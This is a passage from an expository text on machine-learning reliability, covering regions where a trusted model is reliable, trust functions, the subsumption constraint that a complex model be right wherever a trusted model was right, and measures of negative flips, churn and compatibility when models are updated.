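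Ash on cars is also weak evidence about the index, which for smoke mostly reflects fine particles too small to see. Sacramento County's *Smoke Continues Coarse Particles Likely to Wane* describes a later episode in which coarse particles reached extremely high levels while some fine-particle monitors showed no unhealthy readings.

A machine-learning model may not have produced the reading. Google had launched the air-quality card in March 2018, months before these fires, and users soon noticed that Beijing's score had dropped from 187 to 42 within about 20 hours. In a statement reprinted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Air Quality & Pollution Widget Smells Off?* (2018), BreezoMeter replied that the weather had changed. It added that the card showed only the latest data from the government station nearest the city centre, and that its fuller model was on its own website. The company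 may have changed the card by August, but if it hadn't, the "good" reading may have been an official measurement that was out of date or came from an unrepresentative place. Rudin writes that we will never find out how the reading went wrong, and the secrecy of the method is a large part of the reason.

Whatever the cause, a comparison with the official index could have caught the error. It is fairly clear where the index is reliable, which is near a working monitor and for the pollutants that monitor measures. The index also suits fast-changing smoke because, according to the Sacramento Metropolitan Air Quality Management District, it averages over shorter periods when air quality changes rapidly. Google could have required that the card never show "good" close to a monitor reading above 100. BreezoMeter could still have added detail between monitors, where the official index is less informative.

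Later practice has moved in this direction. 9to5Google's *How to check air quality using Google apps and Search* reports that Google Search now takes its air quality data from the government's AirNow service and the national weather agency. Google Maps also shows readings from PurpleAir, a network of cheap private sensors. KQED's *Making Sense of Purple Air vs AirNow* says these readings are more local and more current than AirNow's but less accurate. The EPA says that Google Maps adjusts the PurpleAir readings with the agency's correction equation.

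A forecast can be unreliable even when measurements of the current air are reliable. *Are Hourly PM2.5 Forecasts Sufficiently Accurate to Plan Your Day?* (2024) examines smoke events in three American cities and compares six forecasts of fine particles with a persistence rule, which assumes that recent pollution levels will continue. In Chicago, all six forecasts substantially underestimated the rise. In San Francisco, the persistence rule captured the high levels. Three events are too few to rank the methods. A persistence rule necessarily misses the hour when smoke arrives, so it might be a trusted model for a city already under smoke, but not for one downwind of a new fire.

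### Estimating the region from data

For the air quality index, geography and chemistry suggest where the region of reliability lies. For most rules, someone has to estimate it from labelled cases, and the obvious way is to measure accuracy separately for each kind of case. Each measurement needs a margin of error. For an observed accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

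$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

A more cautious method uses the theorem above. When testers evaluate a single rule that they fixed in advance, $|F| = 1$ and $\log|F| = 0$. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is then at most the observed error rate plus $\sqrt{\log(20)/2n}$. For the rule tested on younger and older patients, the two methods give:

| Patients | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval | Upper bound on error |
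|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 480 of 500 | 96% | 94.3% to 97.7% | 9.5% |
| Older | 350 of 500 | 70% | 66.0% to 74.0% | 35.5% |
| All | 830 of 1,000 | 83% | 80.7% to 85.3% | 20.9% |

If users accept an error rate of up to 10%, only the younger patients belong in the region. The gap between the two age groups is much too large to be due to chance.

The rule may still perform poorly for some of the younger patients. If all 20 errors fell among 40 patients with kidney disease, the rule would be no better than a coin toss for them. Testers can look for such subgroups by dividing the cases more finely, but error estimates from small groups are less certain. With only 50 younger patients and 48 correct answers, the accuracy would again be 96%, but the upper bound on the error rate would be 21%.

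When testers search through many groups, some will look good by luck. Testers can allow for this by setting $|F|$ to the number of groups they examine. With 20 groups, the bound for the younger patients rises from 9.5% to 11.7%, and that group no longer qualifies. This bound is deliberately loose, and one designed for yes-or-no errors would give about 7%. Choosing a few groups in advance, on medical grounds, is better than searching for favourable ones.

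### Checking whether a case is familiar

Subgroups help only with kinds of cases that testers have seen and thought to separate. Another approach is to check whether a new case resembles the data behind the rule. Fariha and colleagues do this with what they call conformance constraints, which are arithmetic relationships that hold almost exactly throughout the training data. For daytime flights, one such constraint is

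$$-\epsilon_1 \le \text{arrival} - \text{departure} - \text{duration} \le \epsilon_2$$

with small values of $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$. In the four daytime flights that they print, the middle expression is never more than 5 minutes from zero. For an overnight flight that leaves at 22:30 and lands at 06:10, it is −1,438 minutes.

A linear model trained to predict delays on daytime flights only had more than four times the average error on overnight flights. The constraint flags those overnight flights without using the model or knowing the actual delays. It also avoids some false alarms. A method that looks for rare cases might flag a long daytime flight because the training flights were short, even though the model predicts delays on such flights well.

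Fariha and colleagues find such constraints using principal component analysis, a standard method that rewrites the columns of a dataset as weighted sums. Analysts usually keep the sums that vary most from case to case, but the useful ones here are those that hardly vary, because a model may come to depend on a relationship that never changed during training.

Other methods measure distance directly. de Bie, Lucic and Haned (2021), in *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor*, worked with a large retailer that forecast sales with simple, transparent models. Its staff were interested in more complex ones but worried that they would not be able to tell when these were wrong. The method finds the training cases most similar to a new case, leaving out the tenth that the model had predicted worst, and computes

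$$T = -\big(\beta d_1 + (1-\beta)\, d_2\big)$$

Here $d_1$ is the average distance to those similar cases, $d_2$ is the gap between the prediction and their average outcome, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. A score far below zero suggests a larger error. Across 117 combinations of datasets and models, the average correlation between the score and the size of the error was −0.56, where −1 would be perfect. The correlation was weaker, between −0.16 and −0.51, for models trained on white wines and tested on red ones. The score is useful for deciding which predictions to review, but its correlation with error is too weak for it to define a region of reliability by itself.

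This kind of check would not have caught the asthma fault in the pneumonia models, because an asthma patient whom a doctor sends home looks just like the asthma patients in the training records.

### Learning when to believe a weak source

It is also possible to train a second model to predict when the first is right. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, do this for small language models. A trust function $\tau$ gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Any threshold $\theta$ then defines a candidate region:

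$$R_\theta = \{x : \tau(x, g(x)) \ge \theta\}$$

One method trains a large model, the student, on answers from a smaller one, the teacher, when correct answers are scarce. The teacher first answers questions from a labelled dataset, and researchers mark each answer right or wrong. They then train a small neural network, the trust function, to predict these marks from the teacher's internal activations at the end of its answer. Finally, the teacher answers new questions without labels, the trust function scores the answers, and the student trains on those with the highest scores.

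A model that is poor overall can still be accurate within a narrow region. In chess, the teacher found the best move in only 6.9% of test puzzles, yet about 95% of the answers that the trust function selected were correct, mostly on easier puzzles. In multiple-choice questions, the teacher scored 52.6% on the test questions, but 98% of the selected answers were correct. In one set of hard mathematics problems, only 69% of the selected answers were correct, which might be adequate for training a student but would be far too low for a trusted model in medicine.

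Four of the student results, as percentages of test questions answered correctly, show how much the selection helped:

| Task and student | Teacher | Student trained on unfiltered answers | Student trained on selected answers | Student trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
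| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Selection helped in every row, though often only slightly, since students already learned a lot from unfiltered answers. In one chess setting, the student did better than one trained on the dataset's solutions, partly because some moves the dataset marks as wrong are stronger than its listed solution. In the other chess setting, selection closed only a fifth of the gap.

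Uzunoğlu and colleagues choose the threshold by applying the same cautious bound as in the patient example to a small set of labelled cases from the new task. They take the lowest threshold at which the bound on the error rate stays within 10%. In their demonstration, this kept 16.1% of the answers, and the actual error rate among them was below the 10% target. They didn't correct for trying many thresholds here, so the stated confidence is somewhat too high.

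A points score has no internal activations, so a trust function for it would have to use the case's inputs and the score's answer instead. It would also need many labelled cases. In chess, the AUC of the trust function was 0.76 with 100 training examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. A neural trust function is itself a black box, so people would need to test the region it selects rather than assume its scores are right.

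Such a test has to use cases from the setting where people will rely on the rule. Trust functions trained on one set of multiple-choice questions worked well on average on other sets, with an AUC of 0.92 for the smallest Qwen3 teacher. When a trust function trained on chess was applied to multiple-choice questions, the AUC fell to 0.56, barely better than guessing.

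## Requiring the complex model to be right wherever the trusted model was right

In a 2017 workshop paper, *Reliable learning by subsuming a trusted model*, Speicher, Zafar, Gummadi, Singla and Weller proposed constraining a complex model with the cases that a trusted model gets right. Weller's homepage (Weller, 2026) lists the subtitle as "Safe exploration of the space of complex models". The workshop was ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, and its announcement opens with the question of when people can trust a system that has performed well in the past to keep doing so.

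*Trust-Based Cloud Machine Learning Model Selection For Industrial IoT and Smart City* (Qolomany, Mohammed and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that requires the complex model to be correct at least on all the data points where a trusted model was already correct. The mathematics below is reconstructed from the paper's one-sentence description and may differ from the original formulation.

### The constraint in training

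Write $t(x)$ for the trusted model's answer to case $x$ (the rule called $g$ above) and $f(x)$ for the complex model's answer. Training then solves

$$\min_{f \in F} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(f(x_i),\, y_i) \quad \text{subject to } f(x_i) = y_i \text{ for every } i \text{ with } t(x_i) = y_i$$

The subsumption constraint requires $f$ to be right on every training case that $t$ got right. On the other training cases, $f$ is unconstrained, and the loss favors better predictions. Any training case that the finished model gets wrong is therefore one that $t$ also got wrong, so the model is at least as accurate as $t$ on the training data.

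A solver cannot easily handle the condition $f(x_i) = y_i$, because the answer jumps from "no" to "yes" with nothing in between. Many models, however, first compute a score and then answer "yes" if it is positive. Code "yes" as $+1$ and "no" as $-1$, and suppose the score is linear in the model's parameters:

$$s(x) = w \cdot \varphi(x)$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is a list of quantities computed from the inputs, and $w$ is the list of weights learned in training. Such a model can still be complex, since $\varphi(x)$ may contain thousands of products and other nonlinear functions of the inputs, or the outputs of a neural network's frozen layers when only the last layer is trained.

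The model is right on case $i$ when the score has the same sign as the label, so that $y_i\,(w \cdot \varphi(x_i)) > 0$. Solvers need "at least" instead of "more than". Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no answer, so if some $w$ satisfies the strict inequality on every listed case, a larger multiple of it satisfies

$$y_i \,(w \cdot \varphi(x_i)) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every } i \text{ with } t(x_i) = y_i$$

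for any chosen margin $\gamma > 0$. The labels and the $\varphi(x_i)$ are known numbers, so each condition is a linear inequality in $w$. With a convex loss such as that of logistic regression, the whole problem is convex, which means that standard solvers can find the best solution and recognise it as the best. The size of the margin does matter if people will read the score as a probability. In logistic regression, $\gamma = 1$ forces the model to give at least 73% to the correct answer on every listed case, while $\gamma = 0.1$ forces only 52.5%.

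When all the layers of a neural network are trained, the conditions are no longer linear in the parameters, so training may miss the best model or fail to find any model that meets the conditions. Developers can still run the trained network on the listed cases and count how many conditions it violates.

An invented example shows a possible drawback of the constraint. Suppose each of 500 patients has finding A, finding B, both or neither, and the outcome is "yes" if exactly one of the two is present and "no" otherwise. The trusted model predicts "yes" whenever A is present. The new model is a points score $b + uA + vB$, where A and B are 1 if present and 0 if not.

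No such score can be right for all four groups. It would need $b < 0$ and $b + u + v < 0$ for the patients with neither or both, which add up to $2b + u + v < 0$. It would also need $b + u > 0$ and $b + v > 0$ for the others, which add up to $2b + u + v > 0$. Something has to give, and the constraint decides what:

| Findings | Patients | Outcome | Trusted model | Most accurate score | Most accurate score under the constraint |
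|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 420 | No | No | No | No |
| A only | 10 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| B only | 50 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | 20 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Right answers | 500 | | 430 | 490 | 480 |

The constraint keeps the new score right about the ten patients who have only A, as the trusted model was, but makes it wrong about twenty others. The new score is still right about 50 more patients than the trusted model is.

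If the trusted model had been the rule "exactly one of A and B", it would have been right on all 500, and no points score could have met the constraint. The usual remedy is to give each listed case a *slack variable* $\xi_i$, which measures how far the model falls short on that case, and to charge for it:

$$\min_{w,\,\xi} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}_i(w) + C\sum_{i:\,t(x_i)=y_i} \xi_i \quad \text{subject to } y_i\,(w \cdot \varphi(x_i)) \ge \gamma - \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

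If $\xi_i = 0$, the model meets the original condition. If $\xi_i$ lies between 0 and $\gamma$, the answer is right but by less than the margin, and if it exceeds $\gamma$, the answer is wrong. The number $C$ sets how heavily shortfalls are penalised. When a model without breaches exists and the loss is convex, a large enough $C$ recovers it. Otherwise the solver finds a compromise, which may not have the fewest wrong answers because the solver minimises total shortfall rather than the number of breaches.

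Adding slack makes the subsumption constraint soft. At the optimum, each $\xi_i$ equals $\max(0,\, \gamma - y_i s(x_i))$, so the method effectively gives extra weight in training to the cases that the trusted model got right. This could help when some labels are wrong, because a label that matches a reliable model's prediction is less likely to be a recording error.

Developers can also avoid the need for slack by choosing a family $F$ that contains the trusted model $t$. A solution then always exists, because $t$ itself meets the constraint. Adding $t$'s answer to $\varphi(x)$ as an extra input guarantees that $F$ contains $t$, since putting all the weight on that input reproduces $t$.

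### Better on average, right where it was right, and the same everywhere

"The new model must respect the old one" could mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse. Suppose that testers run both models on 1,000 cases with yes-or-no outcomes:

| | Complex model right | Complex model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model right | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| Trusted model wrong | 90 | 60 | 150 |
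| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The 40 cases that the trusted model got right and the complex model gets wrong are called negative flips. The 90 that the trusted model got wrong and the complex model gets right are called positive flips.

A requirement to be no worse on average would pass this model, which is right on 90% of cases against 85%. The difference in accuracy depends only on the difference between the two kinds of flip:

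$$\text{accuracy}(f) - \text{accuracy}(t) = \frac{\text{positive flips} - \text{negative flips}}{n} = \frac{90 - 40}{1000} = 5\%$$

The two accuracies alone don't determine the number of negative flips. If the trusted model is 85% accurate and the complex model is 90% accurate on the same 1,000 cases, there could be no negative flips, or as many as 100 if all the complex model's errors fell on cases the trusted model got right.

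This model would violate the subsumption constraint in 40 cases. If developers could fix those cases without changing any other answers, accuracy would rise to 94%, but fixes usually change other answers too. A model that meets the constraint is right on 850 cases plus the positive flips it keeps, so it is more accurate than the unconstrained model only if it keeps more than 50 of the 90.

If the complex model had to agree with the trusted model everywhere, it would fail 130 times, because with only two possible answers the models disagree exactly when only one of them is right. A complex model that met this requirement would give the same answers as the trusted model, with the same 85% accuracy, so there would be no reason to use it. Requiring agreement makes more sense in a limited region where the trusted model is known to be good.

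*On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) uses a related measure of a model's safety, the largest deviation between the model's output and that of a reference model that people already regard as safe. This measure needs no labels, so testers can look for large deviations on cases whose outcome nobody knows. But it counts a positive flip and a negative flip as deviations of the same size. Qolomany and colleagues also measure trust by agreement, but with a group of other models. They consider a model that agrees with three of four others more trustworthy than one that agrees with only two. However, models can share a fault, as the pneumonia models probably did.

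Whether negative flips deserve more weight than other errors is debatable. A wrong answer is just as bad for a patient if the old model would have been wrong too, and blocking the complex model in the example would leave 50 more people with wrong answers. The best reason for treating negative flips as worse is that people adapt to the model they have. Doctors who know that a rule handles young patients well may stop double-checking its answers for those patients, so they are more likely to miss a new error there. This reason is weaker when few people have relied on the trusted model, or when its users check every answer.

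When $f$ and $t$ disagree on a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is right, and under the constraint it must be $f$. In the example, the complex model disagreed with the trusted model 130 times and was right in 90 of those cases, or 69%, whereas the constraint requires 100%.

This requirement amounts to building a detector for the trusted model's mistakes that never raises a false alarm, and reversing the trusted model's answer whenever the detector fires. *Reliable Agnostic Learning* gives algorithms for problems of this form, where a classifier has to avoid one type of error, such as a spam filter that must not discard genuine mail. A detector that never fires raises no false alarms, but the complex model then only copies the trusted one. The difficulty is to find some mistakes without raising any false alarms.

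### The accuracy cost of changing one prediction

Each listed case fixes one prediction, and the other predictions may have to change to make room for it. Bhatt, Weller and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Accuracies for Alternative Models*, measured how much accuracy it costs to change the answer for a single person. Two of the four researchers, Zafar and Gummadi, had also worked with Weller on the subsumption proposal. They start with a model $f_0$ fitted to the training data and a person $z$, and ask how accurate a model of the same family could be if it had to give $z$ the other answer. In symbols, the cost is

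$$\text{cost}(z) = \text{accuracy}(f_0) - \max_{f \in F:\; f(z) \ne f_0(z)} \text{accuracy}(f)$$

with both accuracies measured on the training data. In their loan example, the first model is 98% accurate and the alternative is 96% accurate, so changing the decision costs two percentage points.

The earlier measure of ambiguity fixed one tolerance for everybody, whereas this one gives each person their own. If reversing a borrower's refusal would mean giving up 10 points of accuracy, the refusal has fairly solid grounds, at least by the standards of that family of models. If it would mean giving up only 0.01 points, the borrower was refused because of little more than the lender's choice of model.

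Bhatt and colleagues report averages for two well-known datasets:

| Dataset | Average accuracy given up | Average number of predictions that change |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (whether a person earns over $50,000) | 0.667% | about 225 |
| COMPAS (whether a defendant reoffends) | 1.437% | about 260 |

The loss of accuracy is small on average, but changing one person's answer also changes the answers of a couple of hundred others, correcting some and making others wrong. In an artificial example with two overlapping clouds of points, Bhatt and colleagues use separate colours for the points that one repair changes from right to wrong (negative flips) and from wrong to right (positive flips).

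Developers who patch negative flips one at a time may therefore create new ones. Imposing all the conditions at once avoids this on the listed cases. This lowers overall performance at least as much as the most damaging single repair would, because a model that meets every condition also meets that one. The total loss can be far less than the sum of the losses from separate repairs, since one change to the weights may repair many cases. The averages are only a rough guide here, because a negative flip is not a typical case. The complex model may be only slightly wrong about it, so that repairing it does little harm to overall performance, or the case may be an isolated one that the rest of the data contradicts.

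Later work measures how firmly the training data support a single prediction. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, look for the smallest set of training cases whose removal would have reversed the prediction. Trying every set would take too long, so they use influence functions to estimate, without retraining, how the model would change if a given case were removed. With simple text classifiers, they could often find a fairly small set. Its size was correlated with the model's predicted probability but provided information beyond it. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) instead counts how many labels would have to change, and shows that some confident predictions depend on few training cases. Its search took 19 or 141 milliseconds per prediction on a collection of film reviews, depending on how the text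 was encoded.

That is fast enough to run every time a complex model departs from a trusted one. If the departure depends on five training records, a person can read them. Yang and colleagues suggest that showing the records are mislabelled or irrelevant gives an argument for overturning the prediction.

### Models that fit every training case

A model that is right on every training case already satisfies the subsumption constraint, because those cases include the ones the trusted model got right. Training with or without the constraint can therefore produce the same model.

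In the extreme case, a look-up table stores each training record with its label and predicts "no" for any other record. It is right on the training data wherever any trusted model is right, but it is useless for new patients. Large neural networks generalise far better, but many can also fit their training data almost perfectly. Such a network could fully satisfy the constraint on the training data and still have 40 negative flips in 1,000 new cases.

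A rigid family of models, like the points scores for findings A and B, cannot fit every case, so the constraint changes the result but may reduce accuracy elsewhere. A very flexible family meets the constraint without being forced to, so adding it brings no benefit. The constraint should be most useful between these extremes, for models whose developers have limited their flexibility to prevent overfitting. These models make some training errors, and the constraint can move the errors away from cases that the trusted model handles well.

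Developers can't solve this problem by imposing the constraint on a second set of labelled cases that they keep out of the loss. The second set would also shape the model, and a flexible model could fit it in the same way. The constraint covers only particular cases, whereas people care about cases of that kind in general. Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023), in *DeepSaDe*, object to methods that enforce a rule in training without guaranteeing it for all possible predictions, and they design networks that guarantee it. But their guarantee needs a rule that depends only on the inputs, and "be right where $t$ is right" also depends on the outcome, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction.

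### Outcomes that are partly chance

The examples so far have assumed that the inputs determine the outcome, but in medicine and criminal justice they rarely do. If 100 patients have identical inputs and each has a 70% chance of "yes", a trusted model that predicts "no" for all of them will be wrong for about 70 and right for about 30.

The best possible model predicts "yes" for all 100 and is right about 70 of them. It is wrong about the other 30, which the trusted model got right. No amount of data or computing power can prevent this, because nothing in the inputs distinguishes the 30 from the 70.

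To meet the constraint, a model would have to predict "no" for those 30 patients, and therefore for all 100, because their inputs are identical. Its accuracy in this group would fall from 70% to 30%. A single training patient with the outcome "no" is enough to force this. If the training data contain $k$ such patients, the chance that all of them have the outcome "yes", which would allow the model to predict "yes", is $0.7^k$, or under 3% for ten patients.

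More data therefore makes the constraint stricter. If the trusted model is sometimes right on a group of identical cases, a growing dataset will eventually include one of those successes, and the complex model must then make the same prediction for the whole group. When outcomes are random everywhere, the constraint gradually forces the complex model to agree with the trusted model everywhere, which rules out any improvement.

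Real patients are seldom identical on 46 inputs, so a flexible model can also meet the constraint on the training data by memorising noise. It can tell the 30 apart from the 70 by accidental details, such as a heart rate of 91 instead of 92, so the constraint encourages overfitting.

A milder version allows departures from the trusted model when the evidence is strong enough. Let $p$ be the probability that the complex model's answer is right in a case where the two models disagree. Departing gains a positive flip with probability $p$ and a negative flip with probability $1-p$. If people regard a negative flip as $c$ times as bad as a positive flip is good, departing is worthwhile when

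$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 1$, the threshold is 0.5, and the model maximises accuracy. With $c = 9$, the threshold is 0.9, so the model would keep the trusted model's "no" for the group of 100 patients. The strict constraint is the limit in which $c$ is infinite and the threshold is 1, which requires certainty. A large finite $c$ seems closer to what a hospital would want, but it relies on the complex model's probabilities being accurate, which testers would have to check separately.

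Random outcomes also make "right" and "wrong" a poor summary of how good a model is. *Regression and other stories* (2026), a statistics textbook, gives the example of a disease that 1% of people have. One model gives everyone a 1% risk. A better one identifies some people with a risk as high as 40%. Neither model gives anyone a risk above 50%, so both predict "no disease" for everybody and have an error rate of 1%. A doctor would much rather have the second model, but the subsumption constraint would treat the two as equal because there are no flips of either kind between them.

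The constraint becomes even stricter when it is applied to probabilities by requiring that the complex model's loss be no higher than the trusted model's in each case. Suppose the trusted model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the complex model gives it 0.7, which is the true value. Whenever the outcome is "no", the complex model has the higher loss because it gave "no" a probability of only 0.3, while the trusted model gave it 0.7. To meet the requirement, the complex model must give "yes" at least 0.3 when the outcome is "yes" and at most 0.3 when it is "no". Wherever both outcomes occur among identical cases, it therefore has to copy the trusted probability exactly.

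Comparing average losses within groups avoids this problem. Under the logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, the trusted model averages 0.95 on this group and the complex model averages 0.61. Requiring the complex model to be no worse on average within each of several groups, such as patients under 60, would allow this improvement but still block a model that got better on older patients by getting worse on younger ones. The requirement doesn't protect individual patients, and someone has to choose the groups in advance.

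### Faults that the labels confirm

The constraint treats the recorded outcome as the correct answer, so it would have preserved the asthma fault. Suppose a hospital had chosen the project's logistic regression, before its repair, as the trusted model. Most of its "low risk" answers for patients with asthma matched the records, so those answers would have been listed as successes, and every later model would have had to rate the same patients low risk.

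A trusted model that correctly treated asthma as dangerous would not have helped much. If doctors wrote a rule rating pneumonia patients with asthma as high risk, and 5% of those patients died in the records, the rule would count as wrong about the other 95%. The constraint would then apply only to the patients who died. Subsumption can pass on a trusted model's predictions only where they match the records, so knowledge that corrects the records, such as the doctors' knowledge of asthma, has to enter training in another way.

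The region of reliability gives some protection against a simpler problem, which is that a poor rule is often right by luck. For the rule tested earlier on younger and older patients, the plain constraint would list all 830 successes. But 350 of them concern older patients, for whom the rule is not a trusted model, so there is little reason to make a better model defer to it there. Restricting the constraint to the region,

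$$f(x_i) = y_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ with } x_i \in R \text{ and } t(x_i) = y_i$$

leaves 480 conditions. The complex model can then learn about older patients freely. The younger patients are also where the rule's successes are least likely to be accidents, although with an error rate of 4% the group probably still contains some cases that chance decided.

### Zero violations on held-out cases

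A flexible model can meet the constraint on training data without learning anything, so the useful evidence comes from labelled cases not used in training. If testers run both models on $m$ such cases and find no negative flips, the true rate of negative flips, $q$, could still be as high as about $3/m$ at the 95% level, by the same calculation used earlier for serious errors. With 1,000 cases, that upper limit is about 0.3%, or 300 people a year in a health system that uses the model for 100,000 patients annually.

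The bound also sets a minimum for the complex model's accuracy. Only negative flips can make the complex model less accurate than the trusted one, so its accuracy is at least the trusted model's accuracy minus $q$. If testers find no violations in 1,000 cases, they can say with 95% confidence that the complex model is at most 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the trusted one on cases from the same source.

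This calculation does not depend on how the complex model works, so the model can be a black box of any size, provided that its developers fixed it before the test. *Hypothesis Filtering* builds a general method on this principle. It attaches a filter to a learning algorithm and lets through only models that pass a statistical test. The time the test takes does not depend on the algorithm or the complexity of the subject.

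How much the test shows depends on which cases testers count. If the trusted model was right on 850 of the 1,000 cases, the negative flip rate among its successes could be as high as 3/850, or 0.35%. The number of disagreements may be more informative, because a complex model can pass the test by rarely departing from the trusted one. If it departed only 20 times and was right every time, the chance that its next departure is wrong could still be about 14%.

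The bound also assumes that developers use the held-out cases only once. If they retrain and retest on the same cases until they find no violations, the final result will be partly luck. Allowing for $K$ attempts replaces $3/m$ with roughly $\ln(20K)/m$, so 20 attempts double the bound to about $6/m$.

When outcomes are partly random, even an excellent model will seldom get through a test without a negative flip. If it departs from the trusted model in 100 cases and is 90% likely to be right in each, about ten negative flips are expected, and the chance of none is roughly 1 in 38,000. A hospital that insisted on zero would reject almost every useful model. It could instead decide in advance the highest rate it will accept and compare it with the upper limit from the test. In 1,000 cases, one negative flip is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.47%, and five with a rate of up to about 1.05%.

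## Measuring and reducing new errors when a model is replaced

Eliminating negative flips is seldom realistic, so developers usually try to count and reduce them. Most research on this comes from companies that regularly replace one model with another. In this work, the old model serves as the trusted model, although it is often a black box itself and people may trust it mainly because they are used to it. "Regression" in this literature means a fault that an update introduces, not the statistical method.

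### Users who have learned when the old model is right

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied what happens when an update makes users' knowledge of a model's weak spots out of date. Participants saw a system's recommendation and either accepted it or worked out the answer themselves. Partway through, the researchers replaced the system with a more accurate one. When the new system made errors in cases where the old one had been reliable, the person and the system together could do worse than before the update.

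The 1,000-case example with 40 negative flips shows how this can happen. Suppose doctors have learned exactly which 850 cases the old model gets right. They accept its answers there and decide the other 150 cases themselves with 90% accuracy, so they get 850 + 135 = 985 right. If they keep the same habits after the update, they will accept 40 wrong answers and get only 945 right. The model's accuracy has risen from 85% to 90%, but the team's has fallen from 98.5% to 94.5%. Doctors who learned the new model's weaknesses equally well would get 990 right, so the harm lasts only until they learn them. Real doctors know a model's weaknesses less exactly, so both the benefit of their old habits and the harm from the update are smaller.

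Users may be slow to adjust their trust in a system after an update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and another in which telling users about an update helped repair trust after failures. Updates are routine in medicine. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) mentions that one American cancer centre updates its prostate cancer models every year.

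### Churn, negative flip rate and compatibility score

Researchers use several measures of how much an update changes. For the 1,000 cases they give:

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Churn | Cases on which the two models differ, out of all cases | 130/1,000 = 13% |
| Negative flip rate | Negative flips, out of all cases | 40/1,000 = 4% |
| Compatibility score | Cases both models get right, out of those the old model got right | 810/850 = 95.3% |
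| Relative negative flip rate | Negative flip rate, divided by old accuracy × new error rate | 4%/(85% × 10%) = 47% |

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as a share of all cases, as in the table. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides instead by the cases that the old model got right, which gives 40/850, or 4.7%. This second version equals 100% minus the compatibility score.

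A compatibility score of 95.3% is less impressive than it sounds, because with accuracies of 85% and 90% the score cannot fall below 88.2%. There can be at most 100 negative flips, which would give a score of 750/850. If the two models made their errors independently, we would expect 85 negative flips and a score of 90%. The relative rate compares the actual 40 negative flips with those 85.

Testers can measure churn without knowing any outcomes. Low churn also makes a new model easier to test, because testers need labels only for the cases on which the models differ. *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* (Goh, Cotter and colleagues, 2016) compares an old model that is 70% accurate with a new one that is 75% accurate. If the models differ on only 5% of cases and the new one is right on all of them, about a dozen labels are enough to show that it is better. If they differ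 on 55% of cases, testers need closer to 1,000.

The compatibility score also depends on the cut-off that turns a risk into a "yes". Ötles and colleagues give an example in which both models rank every patient correctly, yet the score is 50%, 75% or 100% depending on the new model's cut-off. They propose comparing pairs of patients instead, one who had the outcome and one who did not. Their score is the share of pairs ranked correctly by the old model that the new model also ranks correctly. If $C$ is a smooth approximation of this score, training minimises

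$$a \times \text{ordinary loss} + (1-a)\,(1 - C)$$

where $a$ sets the balance between accuracy and compatibility. They tested this on intensive-care records, predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay. The score rose by 0.019 compared with standard ways of choosing an update, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.035, and the AUC did not fall significantly.

Because of model multiplicity, negative flips are common even when nothing important has changed. Yan and colleagues compared two large image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5%.

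### Limiting disagreement with the old model

Goh and colleagues put a limit on churn during training. Let $t$ be the old model, $f$ the new one, $u_1, \dots, u_m$ a set of unlabelled cases and $\kappa$ the highest churn that the developers will accept. Training solves

$$\min_{f \in F} \; \text{errors}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{I}[f(u_j) \ne t(u_j)] \le \kappa$$

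They suggest the same constraint for keeping a model that learns continuously close to "a trusted classifier".

To avoid sudden jumps in the count of disagreements, Goh and colleagues treat the new model's answer as a probability of "yes" that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the score $s$ goes from −½ to ½:

$$\sigma(s) = \max\{0, \min\{1, \tfrac{1}{2} + s\}\}$$

This ramp is continuous but not convex, so training proceeds in rounds. Each round replaces the ramp with a convex curve that never lies below it and touches it at the current solution. A solver then finds the best weights for that easier problem, and the next round starts from those weights. No round makes the solution worse, but the procedure can stop before it finds the best one.

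They tested the method on a Google product, where a classifier decides whether to show a user a particular interface element. They had 185,717 labelled cases and 68,892 unlabelled ones, and kept a fifth of each dataset for testing. The new classifier also had to find at least as large a share of the true "yes" cases as the old one. At every churn limit they tried, the new classifier had lower churn and lower error than one trained without the limit. They show the results as curves and do not state the size of the gain. Churn followed the limit less closely on the test cases than on the training cases. They attribute this to overfitting, since the classifier had about 30,000 weights.

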